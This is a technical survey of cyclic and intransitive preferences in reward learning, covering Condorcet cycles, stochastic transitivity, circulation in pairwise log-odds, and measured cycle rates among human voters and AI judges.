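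A Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the number of alternatives grows, though more slowly. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that under impartial culture with three voters and $n$ alternatives, the chance of a winner falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of alternatives halves it. A winner is much rarer under some other distributions of rankings.

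### The reach of the theorem

Liu and colleagues extended their result beyond impartial culture to rankings in which some responses are better than others. They assume what they call the Luce model, which uses the Plackett–Luce formula for rankings, with weights $e^r$ that stay between fixed positive bounds. Since pairwise preferences under Plackett–Luce follow Bradley–Terry, the pairwise preferences of the annotators' population contain no cycles.

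The cycles in the theorem come from the finite panel. For the three responses with weights 3, 2 and 1 from the previous section, three annotators drawn from the population form a cycle with probability 1/30. With 101 annotators, the probability is below one in a thousand, because a cycle would require a majority of the panel to prefer C to B or C to A, while 67% of the population prefers B to C and 75% prefers A to C.

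This is why the constants in the theorem depend on the size of the panel. If the weights lie between $a$ and $b$, the proof guarantees that a given triple forms a cycle with probability at least $(a^2/6b^2)^m$ for $m$ annotators (with a slightly different argument for four). When weights differ by up to a factor of 3 and there are 20 annotators, the proof needs about $10^{35}$ responses to guarantee even odds of a cycle. The bound is very loose. For three annotators, the formula gives about 1 in 157,000 rather than 1/30. Still, the theorem guarantees little for large panels and moderate numbers of responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses, and they leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both grow.

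Cycles can disappear in the opposite limit, where the set of alternatives is fixed and the number of voters grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Mallows model, in which the probability of a voter's ranking falls exponentially with the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to reach it from a single reference ranking. As the number of voters grows, the alternative at the top of the reference ranking becomes the Condorcet winner with probability approaching 1. This is consistent with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, in which a different number grows.

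How much the theorem matters depends on whom the annotators represent. If a model has to please only three people, a cycle in their majorities is a real conflict. If the three are a sample from a public that follows the Plackett–Luce model, the cycle is sampling error, and fitting one reward to many annotators' comparisons is a good way to remove it. Developers usually treat annotators as a sample. In that case, the theorem is a reason to expect cycles in the majorities of a small panel, but not in the public's preferences. Showing that the public's preferences are cyclic would require evidence of a lasting mix of rankings like that of the 20 annotators.

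### Conditions that rule cycles out

The best-known condition that rules out majority cycles is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that the responses can be placed on a single line, shared by everyone, so that each person has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they lie from it on either side. Length might work this way, with some people preferring short answers, some medium and some long. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this condition is sufficient, and that with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

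With three responses, nobody with single-peaked preferences over length ranks the medium one last. Anyone who prefers the short response to the medium one must therefore rank them short, medium, long. If a majority prefers short to medium, that majority also prefers short to long, which rules out a cycle where short beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short. The same reasoning, starting from the long response, rules out the reverse cycle.

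No arrangement of A, B and C makes the 20 annotators' preferences single-peaked, because each of the three comes last in somebody's ranking. Single-peakedness also fails easily in other cases. Some people may want either a one-line answer or a full explanation and dislike anything in between. Others may care about tone as well as length, so no single scale captures what they like.

Large majorities also rule out cycles among consistent annotators. Each consistent annotator can hold at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the three majority shares can add up to at most 2. If every majority exceeds two thirds, three-way cycles are therefore impossible, which makes longer cycles impossible too. When a pair splits two to one, two people chosen at random from a large group agree about it 5/9 of the time, or 56%. A three-way cycle among consistent annotators therefore needs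 at least one pair with agreement of 56% or less, well below the 73% average that Ouyang and colleagues measured, so such cycles should be concentrated on contested prompts.

Both conditions assume that the same mix of people judges every pair by the same standards. In the example with changing instructions, everyone agreed on every pair, and everyone's rankings were single-peaked, with B in the middle for both accuracy and concision. A cycle still formed because the third pair had different instructions from the other two.

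## How often cycles appear in real comparisons

Published rates of intransitivity range from less than 1% to more than 90%. Much of this spread arises because researchers count different things. Some examine one person's repeated choices, and others examine a group's majority preferences or an AI judge's verdicts. Some count only cycles, while others also count inconsistent ties.

### Counting circular triads

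A circular triad is a set of three responses that form a cycle. Suppose someone has compared every pair among $n$ responses without declaring a tie. In any set of three, either one response beats both of the others and the set is in order, or each response wins once and the set is circular. A response with $w$ wins beats both of the others in $w(w-1)/2$ sets. Subtracting these from the number of all sets gives the number of circular triads:

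$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

For example, suppose five responses win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the 10 sets of three, 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 are in order and three are circular. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 circular sets on average, because a quarter of random sets are circular, so these answers are no more orderly than coin tosses. Even a perfect ranking of five responses is only weak evidence of real preferences, since coin tosses produce one 12% of the time.

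The formula applies to one person's answers and to the majorities of a group, and the two counts of circular triads can differ. In the running example, none of the 20 annotators has a circular triad, but their majorities have one, which is the maximum for three responses.

Coin tossing is an easy standard to beat, so a developer who wants to know whether one reward can fit the data should compare the number of cycles with what the fitted Bradley–Terry model would produce by chance. That number depends heavily on how close the responses are in quality. With one independent label per pair, the expected cycle rate is 25% for equally good responses, 11% if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.75, and 2% if that probability is 0.90. An observed rate of 8% would therefore be four times the expected rate in the last case but only a third of it for equally good responses.

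A single mistake can also create many circular triads, so the number of triads isn't the number of mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who compares 102 items, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher-numbered item in every pair but one. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circular triad, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100.

### One person's repeated choices

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences in individuals is a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. Eight students chose between two gambles at a time from a set of five. They saw each of the 10 pairs 20 times, with other choices in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted the gamble a student chose more than half the time in each pair as the one the student preferred, and some of these preferences formed cycles.

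This method cannot distinguish a person with cyclic preferences from one whose ranking changes between trials, like the adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a corrected statistical test and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues nevertheless counted at least 110 later studies that cited the experiment as demonstrating violations of transitivity or rational choice.

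They then tested Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies against mixtures of consistent rankings, using the limits on sums of choice probabilities from the previous section. Violations were about as common as the false positives expected from a test at the 5% level. This undermines the claim that the experiments showed cyclic preferences, but it does not show that people's preferences are transitive, since a population where a third of people have cyclic preferences can pass the same test.

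In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna designed gambles that were more likely to provoke cycles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

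In one experiment, 100 people made choices from 11 sets of options that were predicted to produce cyclic preferences, and they made each choice twice. A 2020 reanalysis estimated that 11% of the preference patterns followed the predicted cycle and 18% went the opposite way. The evidence of cyclic preferences was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. The data could not show whether a few people had stable cyclic preferences or many people had them occasionally.

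In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each of 22 people with each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum assumed that a person's true preference stays fixed within a session, so if someone answered the same question differently in one session, one of the answers must have been a slip. If a person slips 10% of the time, two answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The slip rate for each question can therefore be estimated from how often the two answers differ, without assuming that true preferences are transitive.

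Seven of the 22 people showed significant evidence of intransitive patterns at least some of the time. Most of the others had data consistent with transitivity. Fourteen people showed evidence of changing their true preferences during the study, and 21 tended to give answers that differed more between sessions that were further apart.

Birnbaum also disputes the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, because it does not allow for slips. No mixture of rankings fits their second adviser, but someone with the fixed ranking A, B, C would produce the same numbers by slipping on 10% of the choices in the first two pairs and 30% in the third. The test can therefore wrongly reject transitivity as well as miss real cycles.

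Seven people in 22 is good evidence that some individuals have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often annotators have them, because Butler and Pogrebna designed the gambles to produce cycles and nobody selects responses to a prompt that way. The changes over time may matter more for annotation, because if someone compares A with B in one month and C with A in another, the two answers may come from different rankings.

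### Groups and electorates

Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 data sets that pool choices from many people. In 12 of them, the pooled shares fell outside the range that mixtures of consistent rankings allow, but only four of these deviations were statistically significant. Chance alone could produce about five significant results in 107 tests at the 5% level. The researchers put little weight on this result because some of the experiments let people revise earlier answers, which makes the choices less independent than the test assumes.

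These data sets are therefore compatible with groups of consistent individuals, but such groups, like the 20 annotators, can still have cyclic majorities.

The closest evidence on majority cycles comes from electorates. Researchers in Mainz looked for Condorcet cycles in survey rankings and found almost no robust case, far below the 8.8% that impartial culture predicts for three alternatives and large electorates. One plausible reason is that voters often place parties roughly on a line from left to right, which makes preferences closer to single-peaked. Responses from a language model may differ in accuracy, tone, length and caution at once, so the low rate may not carry over to them.

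### Votes on AI models

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests that fit on 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024, covering 129 models.

They expected it to fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them depends on the few things that differ. A small improvement should therefore win more consistently than it would against an unrelated model, where many other differences also affect the vote. To measure this, they added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of models $i$ and $j$:

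$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\left(k_{ij}(s_i - s_j)\right).$$

They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it at 1.37 for two versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, leaving out ties, while their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 on 53 newer models showed an effect in the same direction, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The size of the effect for versions depends on ties, which are also more common between related models. When the researchers counted every tie in the main data set, the multiplier fell from 1.37 to 1.21.

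This misfit does not produce a cycle. Because $k$ is positive, a majority still prefers the higher-scoring model in every pair, but the scores get the size of that majority wrong. Correcting for related models moved no model by more than three places on an Arena-style leaderboard.

Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a model that can represent cycles, but it predicted held-out votes almost no better. The more flexible alternatives they tried, including this one, reduced average prediction error by at most about 0.02% and did worse on pairs of models missing from the training data. Cycles between whole models therefore seem to have little influence on Arena votes.

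Cycles between individual responses could still be common. A model's win rate is an average over many prompts. If three models formed a cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the other half, their overall win rates could be equal. Arena votes cannot show whether this happens because each prompt receives only one vote, on one pair of answers.

The misfit between related models may not carry over to reward models, because a reward model scores individual responses. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from the same policy, but the effect wasn't clear in the training data alone.

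### AI judges and the same three responses

AI judges make it easy to compare all three pairs, and several groups have done so. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares responses from different models. The researchers chose four trios of models, some close in overall quality and some far apart. For each prompt, the judge compared the three responses in pairs, seeing each pair twice in each order. The researchers then averaged the probabilities that the judge gave to each response.

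They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. With wins, ties and losses, the three comparisons among A, B and C have 27 possible outcomes, and 14 of these fit no ranking, even one that allows ties. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Someone who cannot see small differences would give such answers without having cyclic preferences.

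With the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% to 8.45% of prompts had one of the 14 patterns. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20.87% to 22.86% did. Without the band for ties, the rates fell to 0.25% to 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% to 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so most of the difference between the judges came from ties. On over 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one pair changed with the order of the responses, and averaging the two orders turned many of these reversals into ties.

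Order also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. In the trio with the closest models, it gave the same verdicts in both orders on all three pairs for 217 prompts, and only one of these prompts produced a violation. The other 588 prompts produced 67. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning can be intransitive even without an effect of order, but for this trio only that one prompt supports the conclusion.

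The researchers found no cycle among their 20 models when they compared overall win rates. When they used a single judgment per pair in a random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Some cycles between models on leaderboards may therefore come from how the benchmark collects judgments.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report higher cycle rates for questions that need long answers. They asked each LLM judge about every pair three times and took the majority verdict. Cycles made up 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

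They also point out that some sets of three are not testable. If B beats both A and C, the remaining comparison cannot complete a cycle. Leaving out such sets raises the rate of cycles. If the labels are arbitrary, a set without a cycle is testable only a third of the time, because the response shared by the first two comparisons must rank in the middle. If the published rates cover only testable sets, they correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all sets of three.

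The highest figures come from *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which AI judges compared seven models' responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. The paper reports a "non-transitivity" of 67.96% with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge. This is the share of responses that belong to a non-transitive group, not the share of sets of three that form a cycle. Two responses are in the same group if each can be reached from the other by following wins. Ties count as wins in both directions, and a pair also counts as tied if the judge's verdict changes with the order in which the responses are shown.

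Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that the worst beats the best. Then 5 of the 35 sets of three are circular, or 14%, but all seven responses belong to one group, so the measure gives 100%. It also gives 100% if the worst ties with the best, even though there are then no strict cycles. A figure of 68% can therefore occur even when few sets of three are circular.

The table sets these measures beside what a judge would score by choosing at random. These chance rates follow from the definitions.

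| Study | Judge | What counts | Reported rate | Rate at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts with a violation, no band for ties | 0.25–2.86% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompts with a violation, no band for ties | 0.25–1.99% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts with a cycle or inconsistent ties | 3.98–8.45% | 52%, if ties are as likely as wins |
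| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompts with a cycle or inconsistent ties | 20.87–22.86% | 52%, if ties are as likely as wins |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cycles | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% | 50% of testable sets |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in a non-transitive group | 67.96% | 96%, without ties |

All of these judges are far more transitive than chance. Readers cannot use the table to rank them, because the prompts, responses and measures differ. The judges are also old for late 2026, so their rates may not apply to current models.

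### What moves an AI judge's rate

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest for the three models closest in overall quality, whether or not the researchers used the band for ties. We would expect this from chance alone, but similar responses can also lead a judge to use different standards for different pairs.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) show how this might happen in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They wrote pairs of responses that followed a prompt's formatting instructions equally well, but made one response more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told four AI judges to consider only the instructions and allowed them to declare a tie. The judges declared one in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When the same judges scored each response separately, they gave both responses the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. If tone decides one close pair and length decides another, the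 verdicts may not form a ranking.

The order in which a judge sees the responses can also create a cycle. Suppose a judge always picks the response shown first. If a developer presents the pairs as A and B, B and C, then C and A, the verdicts form a cycle. If the last pair is A and C instead, the same judge produces a consistent ranking. Showing each pair in both orders removes the cycle, since every pair then ends in a tie.

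The judge's instructions also affect how often violations appear. In the trio of close models, Xu and colleagues found 23 violations among 805 prompts without the band for ties. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing raised this to 47, even though its verdicts then depended less on the order of the responses. Also allowing it to declare ties raised the number to 92, though some of these may be inconsistent ties rather than cycles. With the prompt that allowed ties, Yu and colleagues likewise found higher rates for Qwen2.5-Max, from 72% to 80% depending on the prompt set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model not yet trained as a judge, reached 91% on one set.

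A judge can produce few cycles and still judge badly. For example, one that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that such fixed biases explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo had so few strict cycles despite its sensitivity to order.

Yu and colleagues trained smaller judges either on all of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts or only on those that did not contribute to non-transitivity. Removing the non-transitive verdicts, about a fifth of the data, lowered the average share of responses in non-transitive groups from 64.28% to 50.50%. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Most of the disagreement with annotators remained after this large improvement in consistency, which suggests that it had another source.

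### Labels that cannot contain a cycle

Many preference datasets could not show a cycle even if people's preferences had one. Jahan and colleagues took much of their data from SHP-2, a collection of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 labels a comment as preferred to an earlier one if readers' votes gave it a higher score. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so the labels are transitive by construction, whatever readers would have said about each pair.

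The same holds for ratings. In the PRISM dataset, which Bakshi and colleagues also used, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Converting one person's ratings into comparisons can produce ties but not a cycle. Pooling several people's comparisons can still produce a majority cycle, unless the developer averages the ratings before converting them.

AI judges that score responses separately are transitive for the same reason, provided that each response keeps one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, show that ties between such scores can hide preferences. They had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 9 without explaining its reasoning. When they took its most probable score for each response, 17% of pairs tied. When they instead averaged all its possible scores, weighted by probability, the response that the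 benchmark labels as better scored higher in 72% of those ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Data collected as ratings, vote totals or rankings cannot contain individual cycles, so finding none in such data does not show that each person's preferences are free of cycles.

### The missing measurement for people

There is little direct evidence of how often one person's pairwise judgments of model responses form a cycle. Arena collects one vote per prompt, PRISM collects ratings, SHP-2 uses vote totals, and the InstructGPT annotators gave rankings. None of these sources contains the same person's separate verdicts on all three pairs of responses to one prompt, so they cannot be used to measure how often cycles occur. Xu and colleagues and Jahan and colleagues collected such verdicts from AI judges, but an AI judge's sensitivity to order and wording may differ from a person's.

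To fill this gap, researchers would have to show the same people A and B, B and C, and C and A, separately and with other comparisons in between. Repeating some pairs within a session would show how often people make mistakes, as in Birnbaum's experiment, and repeating them weeks later would show whether their preferences had changed. With enough annotators per prompt, the same data would show whether majority preferences form cycles when individual preferences do not. The prompts should include contested ones, where majority cycles are most likely.

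## What a single reward can and cannot represent

A developer may want a reward to match either the majorities or the percentages in annotators' preferences. Matching the majorities is the weaker requirement, and means that A has a higher reward than B whenever most annotators prefer A. Matching the percentages means that the gap between the two rewards also gives the size of the majority. The logistic loss is designed to match the percentages, because it is lowest when the Bradley–Terry probabilities equal the pooled preferences. A Condorcet cycle makes both requirements impossible to meet, but matching the percentages can be impossible even without a cycle.

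### Matching the majorities

Liu and colleagues proved that if no pair of responses is tied, a single reward can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle. Their proof does not assume a particular formula linking rewards to preference percentages, so when there is a cycle, replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula cannot make a single reward match every majority.

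We have already seen that no reward can match a cycle, because some reward would have to be greater than itself. It remains to show that if there are no cycles, some reward matches all the majorities. We build a chain in which each response beats the next, adding responses one at a time. Each new response goes directly before the first response in the chain that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every response ahead of it beats it, so each response in the chain still beats the next. If a response in the finished chain beat one further up, we could follow the chain down from the upper response to the lower one and return by that win, which would make a cycle. Without cycles, every response therefore beats everything below it, so any rewards that decrease along the chain match all the majorities.

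The cycle in the running example disappears if two of the seven annotators who rank C, A, B swap their lower two choices. B then beats A by 11 to 9, B still beats C, and C still beats A, so the order is B, C, A. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 match these majorities, but so do rewards of 300, 2 and 1. The difference matters because policy training depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

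Ties make cycles harder to find. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. No three of these responses form a cycle, yet no reward matches the four majorities.

### Matching the percentages

The log-odds of a pooled preference $P$ are $\ln(P/(1-P))$, which is 0 for an even split and about 0.20 for a split of 11 to 9. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B equal $r_A - r_B$. Going round three responses, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log-odds must cancel:

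$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

For the original 20 annotators, the sum is instead

$$\ln\tfrac{11}{9} + \ln\tfrac{12}{8} + \ln\tfrac{16}{4} \approx 0.20 + 0.41 + 1.39 \approx 1.99.$$

In terms of odds, the same condition is that the three odds multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 7.3. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare this to currency exchange. If every currency has a consistent price, changing money into a second currency, then a third, then back to the first returns the original amount. If the 20 annotators' odds were exchange rates, each unit would come back as 7.3.

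A sum of zero is also sufficient for three responses. If $r_C$ is set to 0 and A and B are given their log-odds against C, the zero sum ensures that $r_A - r_B$ equals the log-odds of A against B. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general rule that Bradley–Terry rewards reproduce the percentages exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. If annotators have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough, as Jiang and colleagues show. If some pairs are missing, longer loops matter as well. For example, if annotators compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there is no triangle, but the four log-odds must still sum to zero. If the compared pairs form no loop, rewards can reproduce any percentages short of unanimity, so sparse data can pass the test only because it contains no loops to check.

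The group whose majorities give the order B, C, A fails this test even though it has no cycle. Its log-odds sum to −0.20 + 0.41 + 1.39, or about 1.59. B has odds of 1.5 against C, and C has odds of 4 against A. Bradley–Terry would therefore require B to have odds of 6 against A, a majority of 86%, but the actual majority is 55%.

Xing proposes that such mismatches can arise even when all annotators share the same standards, because some differences are harder to notice than others. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, but they prefer A to C only 60% of the time because C's worst fault is hard to see in that comparison. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to about 2, rather than the 0 that a single reward implies. A nearly even split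 can therefore mean either that two responses are about equally good or that people are missing a large difference between them.

Passing the test does not show that annotators would endorse the rewards after careful thought. If everyone slightly favours a familiar format, that preference adds the same amount to the log-odds of a response in that format in every comparison. The additions cancel around each loop, and the fitted reward reproduces the percentages with the bias included.

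Xing also found that the log-odds of human votes in Chatbot Arena have sums that differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. This is consistent with the finding of Bakshi and colleagues that a model able to represent cycles predicted Arena votes almost no better than one that cannot. Their multipliers for related models would make the sums differ from zero without creating a majority cycle. With many votes, a departure from Bradley–Terry can also be statistically clear but too small for modeling it to improve predictions much.

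### Degrees of transitivity

Several conditions, known as stochastic transitivity, fall between matching the majorities and matching the percentages. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. The table shows what share must prefer A to C under each condition.

| Condition | Share preferring A to C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60%, the smaller of the two majorities |
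| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75%, the larger of the two majorities |
| Differences in reward, with a normal curve | 82.3% |
| Bradley–Terry (differences in reward, with a logistic curve) | 81.8% |

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes how these conditions nest. Any model based on differences in reward satisfies strong transitivity, which implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. Without ties, weak transitivity means there is no majority cycle. Zhang and Chen's ranking method assumes an extended version of weak transitivity.

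The group with the order B, C, A satisfies only weak transitivity, because its 55% majority for B over A is smaller than both its 60% majority for B over C and its 80% majority for C over A. Xing's example of the hidden fault satisfies moderate transitivity, because A's majority over C equals the smaller of the other two majorities.

Strong transitivity can be tested without choosing a curve. For any curve on which a larger gap in reward means a larger majority, A's majority over C must be at least as large as both A's over B and B's over C. When strong transitivity fails, changing the curve will not help. When it holds but the log-odds do not cancel, another curve might work, although swapping the logistic curve for the normal would rarely help because the two are so similar.

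Even strong transitivity does not guarantee that some curve will fit. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that models based on differences in reward cover only part of the strongly transitive cases. Four responses are enough to see why. Let A beat B by 70%, C by 75% and D by 90%; let B beat C by 60% and D by 80%; and let C beat D by 60%. Every set of three satisfies strong transitivity. Since A's majority over B is larger than C's over D, any such model needs

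$$r_A - r_B > r_C - r_D, \quad\text{and so}\quad r_A - r_C > r_B - r_D.$$

But A's majority over C is smaller than B's majority over D, which requires the opposite. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) still uses only models based on score differences, as most leaderboards do.

### Scores and circulation

When the log-odds around a loop do not cancel, we can measure how much of them a reward could account for. Jiang and colleagues treat each log-odds value as a flow between two responses, and choose the scores whose differences fit the observed flows with the least total squared error. Those differences are the part that comes from scores. The remainder has no net flow into or out of any response, so it only goes round in loops.

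With three responses and equal weight on each pair, every pair has the same circulating part, which is a third of the sum around the triangle. For the original 20 annotators, that is 1.992/3, or 0.664.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | From scores | Circulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.201 | −0.463 | 0.664 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.259 | 0.664 |
| C over A | 1.386 | 0.722 | 0.664 |
| **Sum** | **1.992** | **0** | **1.992** |

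A response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three. This gives −0.395 for A, 0.068 for B and 0.327 for C. The standard fit minimises logistic loss rather than squared error, so its rewards differ slightly from these scores.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. The circulating part accounts for 62% of the total here, 40% after the two annotators switch and the cycle disappears, 31% in Xing's example, and 100% in the textbook cycle. The split therefore measures departures from Bradley–Terry on a continuous scale, whereas a majority cycle is either present or absent.

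Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the circulating part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A large value means the ranking may be unreliable, but it can result from too few labels as well as from real disagreement.

Where the cycles occur also matters. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners whose preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A single score separates the two groups well, but its order within each group means little. A reward could likewise separate good responses from bad ones without ordering the best ones meaningfully. This would be a problem for training, which pushes the policy towards whichever response scores highest.

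If some pairs of responses have not been compared, Jiang and colleagues split the circulating part into circulation around triangles and circulation that appears only around longer loops. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the scores, but separating the two kinds of circulation can take far more computation when there are many responses.

The count of circular triads is a coarser version of the same idea. If we record each comparison as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the sum around a triangle is 3 or −3 when the triangle is circular and 1 or −1 when its three items can be ranked. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies such a measure to language models' pairwise judgments. Its values are near 1 when there is little circulation and near 0 when circulation is at its maximum. Counting circular triads ignores the size of each majority, so it misses the mismatch in groups like the one with the order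 B, C, A. Some models for scoring pairs, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), keep the circulating part by adding a separate term to the difference in rewards.

### What the reward model can tell apart

So far, each response could have its own reward. A reward model instead turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes the reward from that list, so two responses with the same representation must get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how this constraint interacts with disagreement among annotators.

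They start from the excess loss, which is how much higher the logistic loss is than it would be for a predictor that knew every pooled preference. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be its average over all the pairs that the representation cannot distinguish from that one. Then

$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\right],$$

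where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and the averages run over prompts and pairs. The first term, the embedding loss, is the cost of merging pairs that people judge differently. The second, the agreement cost, is the cost of fitting the merged preferences with a single reward. The division is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair in a merged group, so only the group's average affects the second term.

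The 20 annotators' comparisons illustrate how the terms trade off. For each representation, the table gives the excess loss per comparison under the best possible rewards, averaged over the three pairs.

| What the representation distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 |
| A from the other two | 0.052 | 0 | 0.052 |
| All three responses | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

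If the representation doesn't distinguish any of the responses, the model must predict 50% for every pair. If it merges only B and C, the model still predicts 50% between those two, and predicts that A beats either of them 37.5% of the time, the average of 55% and 20%. If it distinguishes all three, the embedding loss disappears, but no single reward can fit the preferences exactly because they form a cycle. The best rewards remove only about a third of the excess loss from predicting 50% for every pair.

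Dong and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with the textbook cycle. In this example, the lowest total of embedding loss and agreement cost is 0.057 no matter what the representation distinguishes, so a richer representation reduces embedding loss but raises agreement cost by the same amount.

Agreement cost can be substantial even when there is no majority cycle. For the group with the order B, C, A, it is 0.031 when the representation distinguishes all three responses. A high agreement cost is therefore evidence that no reward matches the percentages, though one may still match all the majorities.

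### A lower bound from cycles

Dong and colleagues derive a minimum for the agreement cost from the sums around triangles:

$$\text{agreement cost} \ge \tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\kappa\, C^2\right].$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the log-odds of $\tilde p$ around a random triangle, and $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ among its three pairs. The bound holds because the reward differences cancel around the triangle, so the errors in the three log-odds must add up to $C$, and they increase the loss least when spread evenly. For the 20 annotators, averaging over triangles of three different responses gives a bound of 0.035, fairly close to the true minimum of 0.049.

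A second version of the bound counts only the triangles in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least $\delta$. This ties the bound directly to Condorcet cycles but discards information, because it treats every majority as if it exceeded 50% by only $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5 percentage points, the largest value the 11-to-9 majority allows, the bound for the 20 annotators falls to 0.003.

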